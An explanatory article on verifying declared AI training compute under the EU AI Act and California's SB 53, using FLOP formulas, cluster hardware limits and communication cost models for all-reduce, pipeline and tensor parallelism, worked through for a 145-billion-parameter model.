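# Checking declared AI training compute against cluster hardware and communication cost models

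## What a compute declaration says and how it can be estimated

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so lawmakers in the European Union and California use it to decide which models carry extra duties. In both places, the developer calculates and reports the total, which is its declared compute. The regulator or outside researcher who checks that total is the verifier.

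Declared compute can be checked because a cluster of a given size can perform only so many operations in a day. How close it comes to that limit depends a good deal on how long its chips wait for data from one another.

### A training run

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. The developer feeds in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each next token. In the forward pass, the chips compute these predictions from the current parameters. In the backward pass, they compute how a small change in each parameter would change the prediction error. The training program then adjusts every parameter slightly, and the next step begins with a new batch of text.

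A run is a long series of such steps. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reported 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* uses those numbers to calculate a total of about 7 × 10^18 operations. The European threshold is more than a million times higher.

Training at that scale needs thousands of chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Each server holds several chips connected by fast links, and a slower network connects the servers. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the EU's Joint Research Centre. A single H100 working at 40% of its rated speed would have needed about 3,000 years for that run. The Chinese company DeepSeek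 used 2,048 chips of a related type for its V3 model, and xAI's Memphis cluster reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024. Large runs typically lasted two to four months.

Developers split the work in four ways, and large runs usually combine several. Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the batch. Tensor parallelism divides the calculations within each layer among several chips. Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on different chips, and each passes its results to the next. Expert parallelism spreads the many sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model over different chips, with each token passing through only a few of them. All four require chips to exchange data, and chips do no computation while they wait for it.

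### Counting the operations

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP is a count of these operations, and FLOP/s is the rate per second. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is a multiplication followed by an addition. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of models, counts the pair as two FLOP, as chip makers do. Some measuring software counts it as one, so a careless declaration can be wrong by a factor of two from this alone.

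The first standard estimate needs only the size of the model and the amount of text. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because the chips must work out two sets of gradients for each layer, one for its parameters and one for its inputs, and each set takes roughly as much arithmetic as the forward pass. That adds 4 FLOP. With P parameters and D training tokens, the total C is

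C ≈ 6 × P × D.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and get 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. D counts repeated text each time it is used, so text that the developer runs through the model ten times counts ten times.

The formula in this form is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, P must be the number of active parameters, those used for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters and activates 40 billion per token, using the total parameter count makes the compute estimate fifteen times too high.

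The formula also leaves out part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. That part grows with the length of the text. The omission mattered little for Llama 3.1 405B, for which Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a gap of 6 or 7%. The gap would be wider for a model trained mostly on very long texts.

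The formula counts model FLOP, the operations that the training algorithm requires. The chips may execute more. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. This recomputation adds to the hardware FLOP, the operations that the chips perform, but not to the model FLOP. If a developer recomputes the entire forward pass, the chips perform 8 FLOP per parameter and token, while the algorithm requires 6. European developers need not count recomputation, so a verifier who measures operations on the hardware has to subtract it.

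### Multiplying chips by time

The second estimate starts from the machines. In the Commission's notation,

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak FLOP/s of one chip and U the share of that peak which the run achieved.

A chip's peak FLOP/s, as listed on its datasheet, assumes the chip is never idle. It depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. An H100 peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit formats and at about twice that in 8-bit ones. Datasheets may also list a higher speed that assumes many of the numbers are zero, which Epoch AI regards as irrelevant to training. The Commission wants all operations counted equally, whatever their precision. A developer who moves from 16 to 8 bits therefore declares the same compute for the same training, but may finish it in little more than half the time. A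 verifier who assumes the wrong format will miscalculate the maximum compute the hardware could have performed in a given time.

U is harder to estimate. The usual measure is model FLOP utilization (MFU), which is model FLOP/s divided by the chips' combined peak FLOP/s. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20–60% for language models. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for their own memory, for other chips, or for an earlier calculation to finish.

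One of the Commission's worked examples shows how much the estimate depends on utilization. A developer reported 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s for a language model of one billion parameters. The Commission assumed a utilization of 50% and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The same hours on the same chips give 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 20% utilization and 7.9 × 10^23 at 60%, a threefold difference.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when the data allow it, because an estimate from hardware usually requires an assumption about utilization. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique, and does not require developers to disclose details of architecture and data that they regard as secret. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Epoch AI works mainly from published documents, which often omit utilization, while a regulator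 can ask the developer for it.

However, if the developer supplies U, the second estimate repeats the first. A developer calculates MFU by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the FLOP per token, about 6 × P, and dividing by N × H. Putting that value of U into the hardware formula cancels N, L and H and leaves 6 × P × D, which is the first estimate. Agreement between the two figures therefore shows little more than that the developer's arithmetic is consistent. The second estimate tests the first only if U comes from comparable runs, from measurements that the developer does not control, or from a calculation of how fast this cluster could have trained this model.

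### Who must declare, and how accurately

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and treats it as posing systemic risk. The developer, or "provider" in the Act's language, must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most. Developers allocate their compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The two weeks can therefore start before training does. If the estimate is below the threshold, developers must keep monitoring compute throughout the model's development. The notification states the compute to two significant digits and describes how the developer reached that figure.

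Developers of smaller general-purpose models have a lighter duty. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must keep technical documentation that covers computational resources, and the EU's AI Office can request it. Some open-source models are exempt.

The guidelines let a developer use either of the two estimates or any other, provided the result is, "in the providers' best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer must also document its assumptions and uncertainties. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the 30% as a plain condition, but the guidelines' wording makes the developer the first judge of its own error. A developer close to the threshold could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith and send no notification, although the true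 total was 1.04 × 10^25. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.

The declared number is also cumulative, so it covers fine-tuning as well as the main training run. It includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even for samples the developer discards. The developer can leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of separate reward models that score a model's outputs. A cluster's logs may therefore include much work that need not be declared, and may miss work that counts but ran on other machines.

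California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, according to the National Law Review. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a summary in the AGORA database of AI legislation, lists requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting, but none for filing a FLOP figure. If that summary is complete, a developer's compute count helps determine whether the act covers it, but the developer doesn't have to file the count.

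Both thresholds thus rest on self-reports, and probably still do in late 2026. The Commission's timetable brought in fines from 2 August 2026, which makes a false report more expensive but leaves developers to count their own compute. A review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Erben and colleagues had already recommended 10^26, arguing that 10^25 catches too many models. Under a different threshold, developers would still do the counting, though different ones might have to report. In California, the Department of Technology must consider whether parties other than the developer could verify who is covered, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.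 Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

### Overstated and understated declarations

A declaration can overstate or understate the compute a developer used. Overstatement may impress customers or investors, but its legal effect is mostly to subject the developer to duties it could have avoided. Understatement can keep a model below the threshold and so exempt the developer from evaluation, incident reporting and other duties. Erben and colleagues name two main concerns about compliance, which are understatement and training runs that developers never declare.

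They propose collecting several estimates and checking whether the figures agree. They acknowledge that, without access to the hardware, a regulator can only compare one disclosed figure with another, and that honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two. They suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as implausible. That margin is too loose for enforcing a threshold, because a developer that used 4 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 5 × 10^24 would pass with an eightfold gap.

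Overstated and understated declarations require different checks. A cluster of 16,384 H100s training for 60 days in a 16-bit format could perform at most about 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A declaration of 10^26 is therefore impossible, and the verifier can show this using only the chip's datasheet, the number of chips and the length of the run. A declaration of 9 × 10^24 is within the limit. It implies a utilization of about 11%, which is poor, but a badly configured run on a slow network might be that inefficient. To refute this declaration, the verifier has to show that this cluster was very unlikely to have been so slow when training this model.

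## How long data exchanges between chips take

The time chips spend exchanging data partly determines how slow a cluster could have been. A verifier can calculate much of that time from the message sizes, the link speeds and the number of chips taking part.

### A single message

The time to send one message from one chip to another is roughly

T = α + s / B,

where s is the size of the message in bytes and B the bandwidth of the link in bytes per second. The latency α is a fixed delay, the same for a message of any size. It covers, for example, the work of starting a transfer or launching a program on the GPU, according to *Synthesizing Optimal Collective Algorithms* (2020), which found that the formula suits NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips in the same server.

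Latency matters most for small messages. When a message is α × B bytes (latency times bandwidth), the latency equals the transfer time, so the message gets half the link's full speed. Reaching 95% of full speed takes a message 19 times as large. On a 50 GB/s link with a latency of 6 microseconds, these sizes are 300 KB and 5.7 MB. At the same latency, a link twice as fast needs messages twice as large to reach the same fraction of its full speed.

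### Adding up numbers around a ring

In data parallelism, each copy of the model computes its own gradients, and the copies must sum these before updating their parameters. An all-reduce sums the values across chips and gives every chip the result. It is one of several collective operations, which are exchanges involving a whole group of chips.

The obvious method is for every other chip to send its data to one chip, which adds it all up and sends back the total. If n chips hold S bytes each, that chip must receive (n − 1) × S bytes and then send the same amount, while most of the other links are idle.

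A ring spreads the work evenly. Suppose chips A, B, C and D each divide their data into four blocks and send only to the next chip in the ring. In the first step A sends its block 1 to B, while B sends block 2 to C, C sends block 3 to D, and D sends block 4 to A. B adds A's block 1 to its own and sends the sum to C, which adds its own block 1 and sends the result to D. After three steps D has the complete sum for block 1, and each of the other chips has the complete sum for a different block. This half of the operation is called the reduce-scatter. In the other half, the all-gather, the chips pass the complete sums around the ring for three more steps until every chip has all four.

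With n chips, each half takes n − 1 steps, and every chip sends S/n bytes per step. The total time is

T = 2(n − 1) × α + 2(n − 1)/n × S/B.

The latency term grows almost in proportion to the number of chips, while the transfer term rises only from 1.5 × S/B with four chips to just under 2 × S/B with thousands.

Patarasuk and Yuan, in *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations*, proved that the chips cannot complete the exchange with less traffic. Suppose each chip holds one number. Combining n numbers into a total takes at least n − 1 transfers, and delivering the total to the chips that lack it takes another n − 1. Their proof, by induction on the number of chips, shows that no scheme can save transfers by doing both at once. If the 2(n − 1) transfers are divided equally, each chip receives 2(n − 1)/n words, or almost two, for every word reduced. The verifier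 can use this to calculate a minimum transfer time that holds whatever software the developer used, provided the chips send the data uncompressed and do the adding themselves.

### Trees, and the choice of method

A tree needs fewer sequential delays than a ring. Each chip adds the sums from the chips below it to its own data and passes the result up, until the top chip has the total and sends it back down. With 128 chips, the tree has about seven levels, so the data go through about 14 delays, compared with 254 in a ring. This is close to the best possible, since even the reduce-scatter alone needs at least log₂ n rounds for n chips, according to *Optimal, Non-pipelined Reduce-scatter and Allreduce Algorithms* (2024).

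If every chip waited for the whole message before passing it on, the transfer time would be multiplied by the number of levels, as *SignMuon* (2026) points out. Software avoids this by cutting the message into pieces and forwarding each one as it arrives. NCCL, Nvidia's library for exchanges between GPUs, also runs two trees at once. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying NCCL*, explain that almost every chip sits at the bottom of one tree and higher up in the other, which makes better use of the links. For this double tree, Kundu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training*, give the time as

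T = 2 log₂(n) × α + 2(n − 1)/n × S/B.

The table below applies the formulas to 128 chips in separate servers. Each chip has a 50 GB/s (400 gigabits per second) link, and the latency is 6 microseconds. *SHORTCUT* (2025) also cites 128 nodes for data parallelism in training a Llama model.

| Method | All-reduce of 1 GB | All-reduce of 1 MB |
|---|---|---|
| One chip collects everything | 5,080 ms | 5.1 ms |
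| Ring | 41 ms | 1.6 ms |
| Double tree | 40 ms | 0.12 ms |

Latency makes up about 4% of the ring's time for the gigabyte and 97% for the megabyte. The two terms of the ring formula are equal when S = n × α × B, which is 38 MB here and would be about 300 MB with 1,024 chips. So in larger groups, latency matters even for fairly large messages.

Communication libraries have long chosen their method by message size. *Optimization of Collective Communication Operations in MPICH*, by Thakur, Rabenseifner and Gropp, describes a library for scientific computing that minimizes latency for short messages and bandwidth use for long ones. NCCL also has three protocols to choose from for each transfer. According to Hu and colleagues, its standard protocol has a latency of about 6 microseconds per hop and achieves close to full bandwidth. A second protocol cuts the latency to about 1 microsecond but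 achieves only 25–50% of peak bandwidth, partly because it sends a four-byte flag with every four bytes of data. The third has a latency of about 2 microseconds and achieves about 95% of peak bandwidth, but works only on hardware that can write 128 bytes in a single operation.

With the second protocol, the ring in the example would need 0.3 to 0.4 ms for the megabyte. A verifier who knows the hardware perfectly but not which method and protocol the library chose could therefore misestimate the time for a small exchange by more than a factor of ten. For the gigabyte, the choice between ring and tree changes the result by less than 4%. A profiler can help identify whether the library used a ring or a tree. Within a single server, NCCL's tree becomes a chain. *Snoopie* (2026) found with eight GPUs that the chips at the two ends of the chain exchange half as much data as the others, whereas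 a ring loads all chips almost equally.

According to the formulas, the double tree should never be slower than the ring. But when *SpCCL* (2026) compared ring and tree on the Perlmutter supercomputer, the ring was faster at both 50 and 512 MiB. It chose these sizes to test earlier studies, which credited the ring's regular pattern with keeping the links busy. The formulas are better for estimating the rough size of a delay than for ranking methods with similar transfer times.

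### Exchanges within and between servers

A hierarchical all-reduce takes advantage of the faster links inside servers. The g chips in each server first carry out a reduce-scatter among themselves, which leaves each with the server's sum for 1/g of the data. Each chip then runs an all-reduce of that share with its counterparts in the other servers, and an all-gather inside each server completes the operation. With m servers, and rings at both levels, the time is

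T = 2(g − 1)α₁ + 2(g − 1)/g × S/B₁ + 2(m − 1)α₂ + 2(m − 1)/m × S/(g × B₂),

where α₁ and B₁ describe the links inside a server and α₂ and B₂ those between servers. For 128 servers with eight chips each, a single ring through all 1,024 chips would involve 2,046 delays in sequence. The hierarchical version has 268, and 14 of those are on the fast links. In an all-reduce of 1 GB, each network card sends about 250 MB, if every chip has its own card.

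Expert parallelism requires a different exchange, the all-to-all, in which every chip sends different data to every other chip and nothing is summed. If each chip divides S bytes equally among the group and keeps its own share, the transfer takes at least (n − 1)/n × S/B, about half as long as an all-reduce of the same size. In practice the shares are often unequal, because the model assigns tokens to experts during training, and the chip with the most data to send or receive finishes last. Hu and colleagues add that NCCL's basic operations work well when each chip exchanges data with a few fixed partners, but less well when each chip has many.

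With Nvidia's SHARP technology, chips send their data to the network switches, which add it up and return the total. Each chip sends and receives S bytes only once, so the transfer can take close to S/B, about half as long as a ring. Patarasuk and Yuan's minimum per chip does not apply here, because it assumes that the chips share all the transfers among themselves. A verifier who assumed a ring for such a cluster could overestimate the transfer time by nearly a factor of two. Hu and colleagues describe NCCL's support for these switches but leave it out of their analysis because it depends on special hardware.

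### The shape of the network

All these formulas assume that a chip can always send to its partner at the full rate B. In a leaf-spine network, servers connect to leaf switches, and each leaf switch connects to a set of spine switches. Larger clusters often add a third layer. A fat-tree keeps the total capacity the same from layer to layer, so all servers can in principle send to distant partners at once. Builders can save money by installing fewer upward links, which is called oversubscription. If a leaf switch has 32 links to servers and 16 to the spine, its servers get only half their rated speed when they all send through the spine at once.

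The effect of oversubscription depends on the type of exchange. Patarasuk and Yuan showed that a suitably ordered ring avoids contention even on a simple tree of switches, because few of its messages cross between branches. An all-to-all exchange sends most of its data across the network, so oversubscription has its full effect. The pairwise exchanges that many libraries use to reduce latency can also cause contention, because many pairs of distant chips send data at once.

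Rail-optimized wiring connects the first chip of every server to one leaf switch, the second to another, and so on. Within a group of servers, at least, chips in the same position are then one switch apart, which suits the middle stage of a hierarchical all-reduce. A message to a chip in a different position has to either move between chips inside a server first or go up through the spine switches.

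In a torus network, which Google uses for its TPU chips, each chip connects directly to its neighbours in a grid whose opposite edges are joined. Ring algorithms fit this layout well. Messages to distant chips must pass through other chips. *Efficient Direct-Connect Topologies for Collective Communications* (2022) gives the minimum latency of a collective operation as α times the network's diameter, the number of links between the two chips farthest apart. In a torus of 16 × 16 × 16 chips, the diameter is 24. An algorithm that is fast in theory may also perform badly on a torus, since *SHORTCUT* shows that messages crossing several links incur extra delay at each hop and compete for the same links.

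In any of these networks, the slowest link limits the speed of the whole group. Each chip in a ring has to wait for data from the one before it, so if one of the 128 links in the earlier example ran at half speed, the gigabyte would take about 81 ms instead of 41. Yoo, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Easy and Realistic Network Infrastructure Testing for Large-scale Machine Learning*, deliberately degraded a network card during repeated all-reduces on 16 servers. The measured bandwidth dropped, but their simulator still predicted normal performance. They also found that one of their switches had congestion control turned off, which led to lost packets, and they report that Meta traced slow training jobs to switches with mismatched packet-scheduling settings. An equipment list would not have revealed the degraded card or the incorrect switch settings.

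### Measured bandwidth

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured three kinds of connection inside servers in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*. PCIe is the general-purpose connection found in most computers, NVLink joins Nvidia chips directly, and NVSwitch connects them through switches so that every chip can reach every other at the same speed. Between two chips, PCIe needed messages of about 2 MB to reach its full rate of 13.2 GB/s, NVLink needed about 16 MB to reach 48.4 GB/s, and NVSwitch needed about 128 MB to reach 174 GB/s. The faster connections needed larger messages, which is consistent with the single-message formula.

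In all-reduces among four chips, the effective bandwidth, meaning the rate a transfer achieves in practice, was about 1,000 of a possible 1,200 gigabits per second on NVLink and 1,500 of 1,600 on NVSwitch. Li and colleagues attribute these shortfalls of roughly 17% and 6% to the time chips spend synchronizing. On NVLink, a group of four chips achieved about twice the bandwidth of a group of two and three times that of a group of three, because NCCL could run more rings across the available links.

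The NVLink server is listed at 300 GB/s, but each chip has six links that carry 25 GB/s in each direction, or 150 GB/s one way. The listed figure evidently counts both directions. The ring formula requires the one-way rate for B, so a verifier who used the listed figure would overestimate the transfer speed by a factor of two.

All-reduces between servers achieved similar bandwidth with four chips and with eight. Li and colleagues saw no congestion in the core of their leaf-spine network, but the largest model they trained on it used only 64 chips. Each chip in that network had its own network card, whereas the chips in each of their older servers shared a single card, which caused contention.

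*Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger cluster, run by ByteDance, with more than 2,000 servers of eight Nvidia H800 chips each. Three layers of switches connect the servers, and the lower two layers divide them into blocks. Collective operations needed messages of more than about 256 MB to use the full bandwidth, while transfers between two chips needed only about 2 MB. Much of this difference is probably due to how collectives divide their data, since a ring of 128 chips would send 256 MB in 2 MB pieces.

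The switches had as many ports facing up as down, so the network was nominally not oversubscribed. But when He and colleagues spread a group of chips over more blocks, bandwidth fell by up to 17% for collective operations and up to 70% for transfers between two chips. Other users of the cluster had a smaller effect. In a stress test where three jobs, each with thousands of chips, ran constant all-to-alls, the worst loss for any job was about 5%.

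Placement changed training speed much less than these figures might suggest, because training spends only part of its time on the affected exchanges. In a test with 96 chips in two blocks, keeping each pipeline's stages in the same block made training 2.3% faster for a dense model and 1.8% faster for a mixture-of-experts model. Rearranging servers within a single block changed the speed by at most 0.3%. The best arrangement also depended on the chips and the model. On a cluster of smaller L20 chips, one model trained fastest when the data-parallel groups were kept together instead of the pipeline stages.

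The gain was larger in production, where ByteDance's new placement system was 10.6% faster on average than its earlier training system on a run with more than 9,600 chips. The company did not disclose the model's size, so outsiders cannot check the figure against a formula. An error of 10.6% would still be well within the 30% that the European Commission allows in a declaration, so a verifier who knows which blocks the developer used can probably ignore each server's exact position inside them.

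### What a verifier must know about the network

To fill in the formula, the verifier needs the size of each exchange, the number of chips in the group, the method of exchange, and the latency and effective bandwidth of the slowest connection between those chips. The first two follow from the model and how the developer split the work. Specifications give the peak speed of each link, and a wiring plan shows the number of links and any oversubscription.

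Neither document gives the latency, which depends heavily on the software. Both also omit which method and protocol the library used, how close the links came to their rated speed at the run's message sizes, where the developer placed each group of chips, and any faults, wrong settings or traffic from other jobs. Hu and colleagues considered building a model from latency and bandwidth but decided it was impractical because too many such factors affect the result. For instance, four chips in one server perform very differently from four chips in four servers.

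A verifier could fill some of these gaps by timing all-reduces of different sizes on the cluster itself and plotting time against size. As long as the library keeps to one method, the points should lie close to a straight line, whose slope gives the effective bandwidth and whose intercept gives the latency. The formula still leaves out some sources of delay. In *Revisiting the Time Cost Model of AllReduce*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2024) compared a version that includes a term for the additions with measurements on 15 servers and found errors of up to 19.8%. They reduced the maximum error to 2.6% by accounting for the time chips spend reading and writing their own memory and for the congestion when many machines send to one at once. Their network ran at 10 gigabits per second, a fortieth of the speed in the worked example, and they expect the simpler formula to be less accurate on faster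 and larger networks.

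## From data exchanges to the time of a training step

When 64 chips train a model with 145 billion parameters, each chip may take part in 5,760 all-reduces per training step. To estimate how long the step takes, a verifier needs to know what data the chips exchange for each kind of parallelism, how often they exchange it, and how long they compute between exchanges.

### What the chips send

A language model's layers multiply large matrices, and each number in the result is a sum of many products. If several chips split the products of one sum, each has only part of the sum, and they need an all-reduce to add the parts together. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) derive the traffic of both data and tensor parallelism from this principle.

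Data parallelism divides the batch among copies of the model. The gradient of each parameter is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so the copies must combine their partial sums. With P parameters and d copies, each copy receives 2P(d − 1)/d numbers per step, which in a 16-bit format approaches 4 bytes per parameter as d grows. This amount does not depend on the number of tokens in the batch.

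Fully sharded data parallelism, a common variant, saves memory. Each chip stores only a fraction of the parameters and collects the rest from other chips just before it needs them. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this takes 1.5 times as much traffic as ordinary data parallelism. The chips collect the parameters once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, then sum the gradients, and each of these three operations moves half as much data as an all-reduce. Developers often divide a batch into micro-batches, which may be as small as one sequence of text. The chips must collect the parameters again for every micro-batch unless they have enough memory to keep them.

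Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within a layer. A transformer layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block, and the feed-forward block multiplies its input by one matrix and then by a second. Kundu and colleagues describe the usual method, which comes from Nvidia's Megatron-LM software. The chips split the first matrix by columns and the second by rows. Each chip can then do both multiplications without contacting the others, but it ends up with only a partial sum for each number in the block's output. One all-reduce completes the sums. The attention block also needs one, so each layer requires two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. If the chips recompute the forward pass, they perform another two.

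These all-reduces carry activations, the intermediate results for each token. Each token has h values between layers, where h is the width of the model, so a micro-batch of b sequences, each s tokens long, has bsh values, or 2bsh bytes in a 16-bit format. The next block generally cannot start until the all-reduce finishes, so developers usually keep each tensor-parallel group inside one server, where the links are fastest.

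Pipeline parallelism sends activations of the same size, but only from the last layer of one stage to the first layer of the next. The backward pass sends gradients of the same size in the other direction. When a pipeline stage consists of several tensor-parallel chips, they hold identical activations. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, therefore had each of eight chips send one eighth of the data, which the receiving chips reassembled over their fast internal links. This increased training speed by up to 11%.

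Expert parallelism sends each token's activations to the chips that hold its experts and then returns the results, with one all-to-all in each direction.

Tensor parallelism produced more than 99% of the traffic when Li and colleagues trained dense models with 39 to 145 billion parameters. The proportions differ for mixture-of-experts models. *MixNet* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured about 60% tensor traffic and 30% expert traffic for Mixtral 8×7B. Expert traffic exceeded 80% in two models whose experts were each small enough to fit on a single chip.

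### Adding up the parts of a step

Li and colleagues calculate the length of a step for a dense model as

T_step = T_comp + T_tensor + T_pipe + T_data + T_bubble.

The terms are the times for computation, for tensor-parallel, pipeline-parallel and data-parallel traffic, and for the pipeline bubble. The table defines the symbols and gives their values for a worked example. Some symbols differ from those in the earlier formulas.

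| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Parameters | 145 billion |
| l | Layers | 80 |
| h | Width of the model | 12,288 |
| s | Tokens per sequence | 2,048 |
| b | Sequences per micro-batch | 1 |
| m | Micro-batches per step, for each copy of the model | 96 |
| t | Chips that share each layer | 8 |
| p | Pipeline stages | 8 |
| d | Copies of the model | 1 |
| F | Peak FLOP/s of one chip | 989 × 10^12 |
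| μ | Share of peak that a chip reaches while computing | 50% (assumed) |
| B_tensor | Effective bandwidth for tensor traffic | 187.5 GB/s (assumed) |
| B_pipe | Effective bandwidth for pipeline traffic | 50 GB/s (assumed) |
| B_data | Effective bandwidth for data-parallel traffic | not needed for one copy |

The computation time is

T_comp = 8 × P × b × s × m / (p × t × μ × F).

The 8 is the number of FLOP per parameter per token with full recomputation. Each copy of the model occupies p × t chips, and the formula divides the work equally among them.

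The utilization μ differs from MFU in two ways. It covers only the time a chip spends computing, and it includes recomputed operations. With full recomputation the two are related by

MFU = μ × 6/8 × T_comp / T_step.

Li and colleagues found that μ stayed about the same on 1, 16, 32 and 64 chips, as long as each chip held the same amount of the model and processed micro-batches of the same size. A verifier could therefore measure μ on a single chip and calculate MFU from it, instead of relying on the developer's reported utilization.

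The time for tensor traffic is

T_tensor = m × (l/p) × 6 × 2bsh × 2(t − 1)/t / B_tensor.

Each stage has l/p layers, and each layer needs six all-reduces per micro-batch with recomputation. The factor 2(t − 1)/t comes from the ring method. Without recomputation, each layer needs only four all-reduces, which agrees with the traffic Narayanan and colleagues derived in 2021.

The other two kinds of traffic take

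T_pipe = m × 2 × 2bsh / B_pipe

T_data = 2P/(p × t) × 2(d − 1)/d / B_data.

For each micro-batch, a chip in the first stage sends one set of activations and receives one set of gradients, which is why T_pipe contains a 2. In T_data, 2P/(p × t) is the size in bytes of the gradients on one chip.

All these formulas leave out latency and assume that the chips never communicate and compute at the same time. They also omit the time to update the parameters at the end of the step. *Leto* (2026), a system for restarting training after failures, includes that time as a separate term. That time is probably short when each chip has only a few billion parameters to update.

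### The pipeline bubble

At the start of a step, the last pipeline stage has nothing to do until the first micro-batch has passed through all the others. At the end it finishes early, while the backward pass is still on its way to the first stage. The stages in between have gaps of the same total length. Each chip works on m micro-batches and idles for as long as p − 1 of them would take, so

T_bubble = (p − 1)/m × (T_comp + T_tensor + T_pipe).

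If data-parallel traffic is negligible, the bubble's share of the step is (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m). With four stages and eight micro-batches, that is 3/11, or 27%. Narayanan and colleagues instead divide idle time by working time, which gives (p − 1)/m, or 38% in the same case. A verifier who reads a bubble percentage in a developer's report has to find out which ratio was used.

More micro-batches make the bubble smaller, but the batch size limits their number. Suppose a developer trains on batches of 2,304 sequences, with eight pipeline stages and one sequence per micro-batch. With 24 copies of the model, each copy processes 96 micro-batches and the bubble takes 6.8% of the step. With 96 copies, each processes only 24 micro-batches and the bubble grows to 23%.

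Making micro-batches larger helps each chip compute more efficiently but reduces the number of micro-batches. Li and colleagues tested three models using the micro-batch sizes their formulas chose, which were two or three sequences. These were 11%, 12% and 36% faster than micro-batches of six sequences, the largest size that fit in memory.

Developers can also shrink the bubble by interleaving, which means giving each chip several small groups of layers from different parts of the model instead of one large group. With v groups per chip, the bubble is v times shorter, but the chips exchange v times as much pipeline traffic.

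### A model with 145 billion parameters

The model in the table has the same shape as one that Narayanan and colleagues trained on 1,536 Nvidia A100 chips. They used 24 copies of the model on 64 chips each, with batches of 2,304 sequences. The example follows one copy but assumes chips with the peak speed of an H100.

Each step processes 96 × 2,048 tokens, or about 197,000. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, a step requires 2.28 × 10^17 hardware FLOP. The 64 chips together perform 3.16 × 10^16 FLOP/s at half their peak speed, so the computation takes 7.2 seconds.

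The activations of one micro-batch occupy 2 × 2,048 × 12,288 bytes, or about 50 MB. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training traffic, distinguishes the size of such data from the traffic it produces. In an all-reduce among eight chips, each chip sends 1.75 times the 50 MB, or 88 MB, which takes 0.47 milliseconds at 187.5 GB/s. With 10 layers per stage, six all-reduces per layer and 96 micro-batches, the all-reduces take 2.7 seconds in total.

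Pipeline traffic takes about 2 milliseconds per micro-batch, or 0.19 seconds in all. These three parts add up to 10.1 seconds. The bubble adds 7/96 of that, or 0.74 seconds, so the whole step takes 10.8 seconds. The training algorithm requires 1.71 × 10^17 model FLOP per step, which gives an MFU of 25%.

The assumed utilization has the largest effect on the result. If μ is 40%, the step takes 12.8 seconds and MFU falls to 21%. If μ is 60%, it takes 9.6 seconds and MFU rises to 28%.

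The assumed tensor bandwidth is close to the rate Li and colleagues measured for large all-reduces among four chips connected by NVSwitch. The example has eight chips per group and messages of only 50 MB, so the real rate may well be lower. At half the assumed rate, the step would take 13.7 seconds. The pipeline bandwidth is the rated speed of a 400-gigabit network card. Real transfers are slightly slower, but halving this bandwidth adds only 0.2 seconds to the step.

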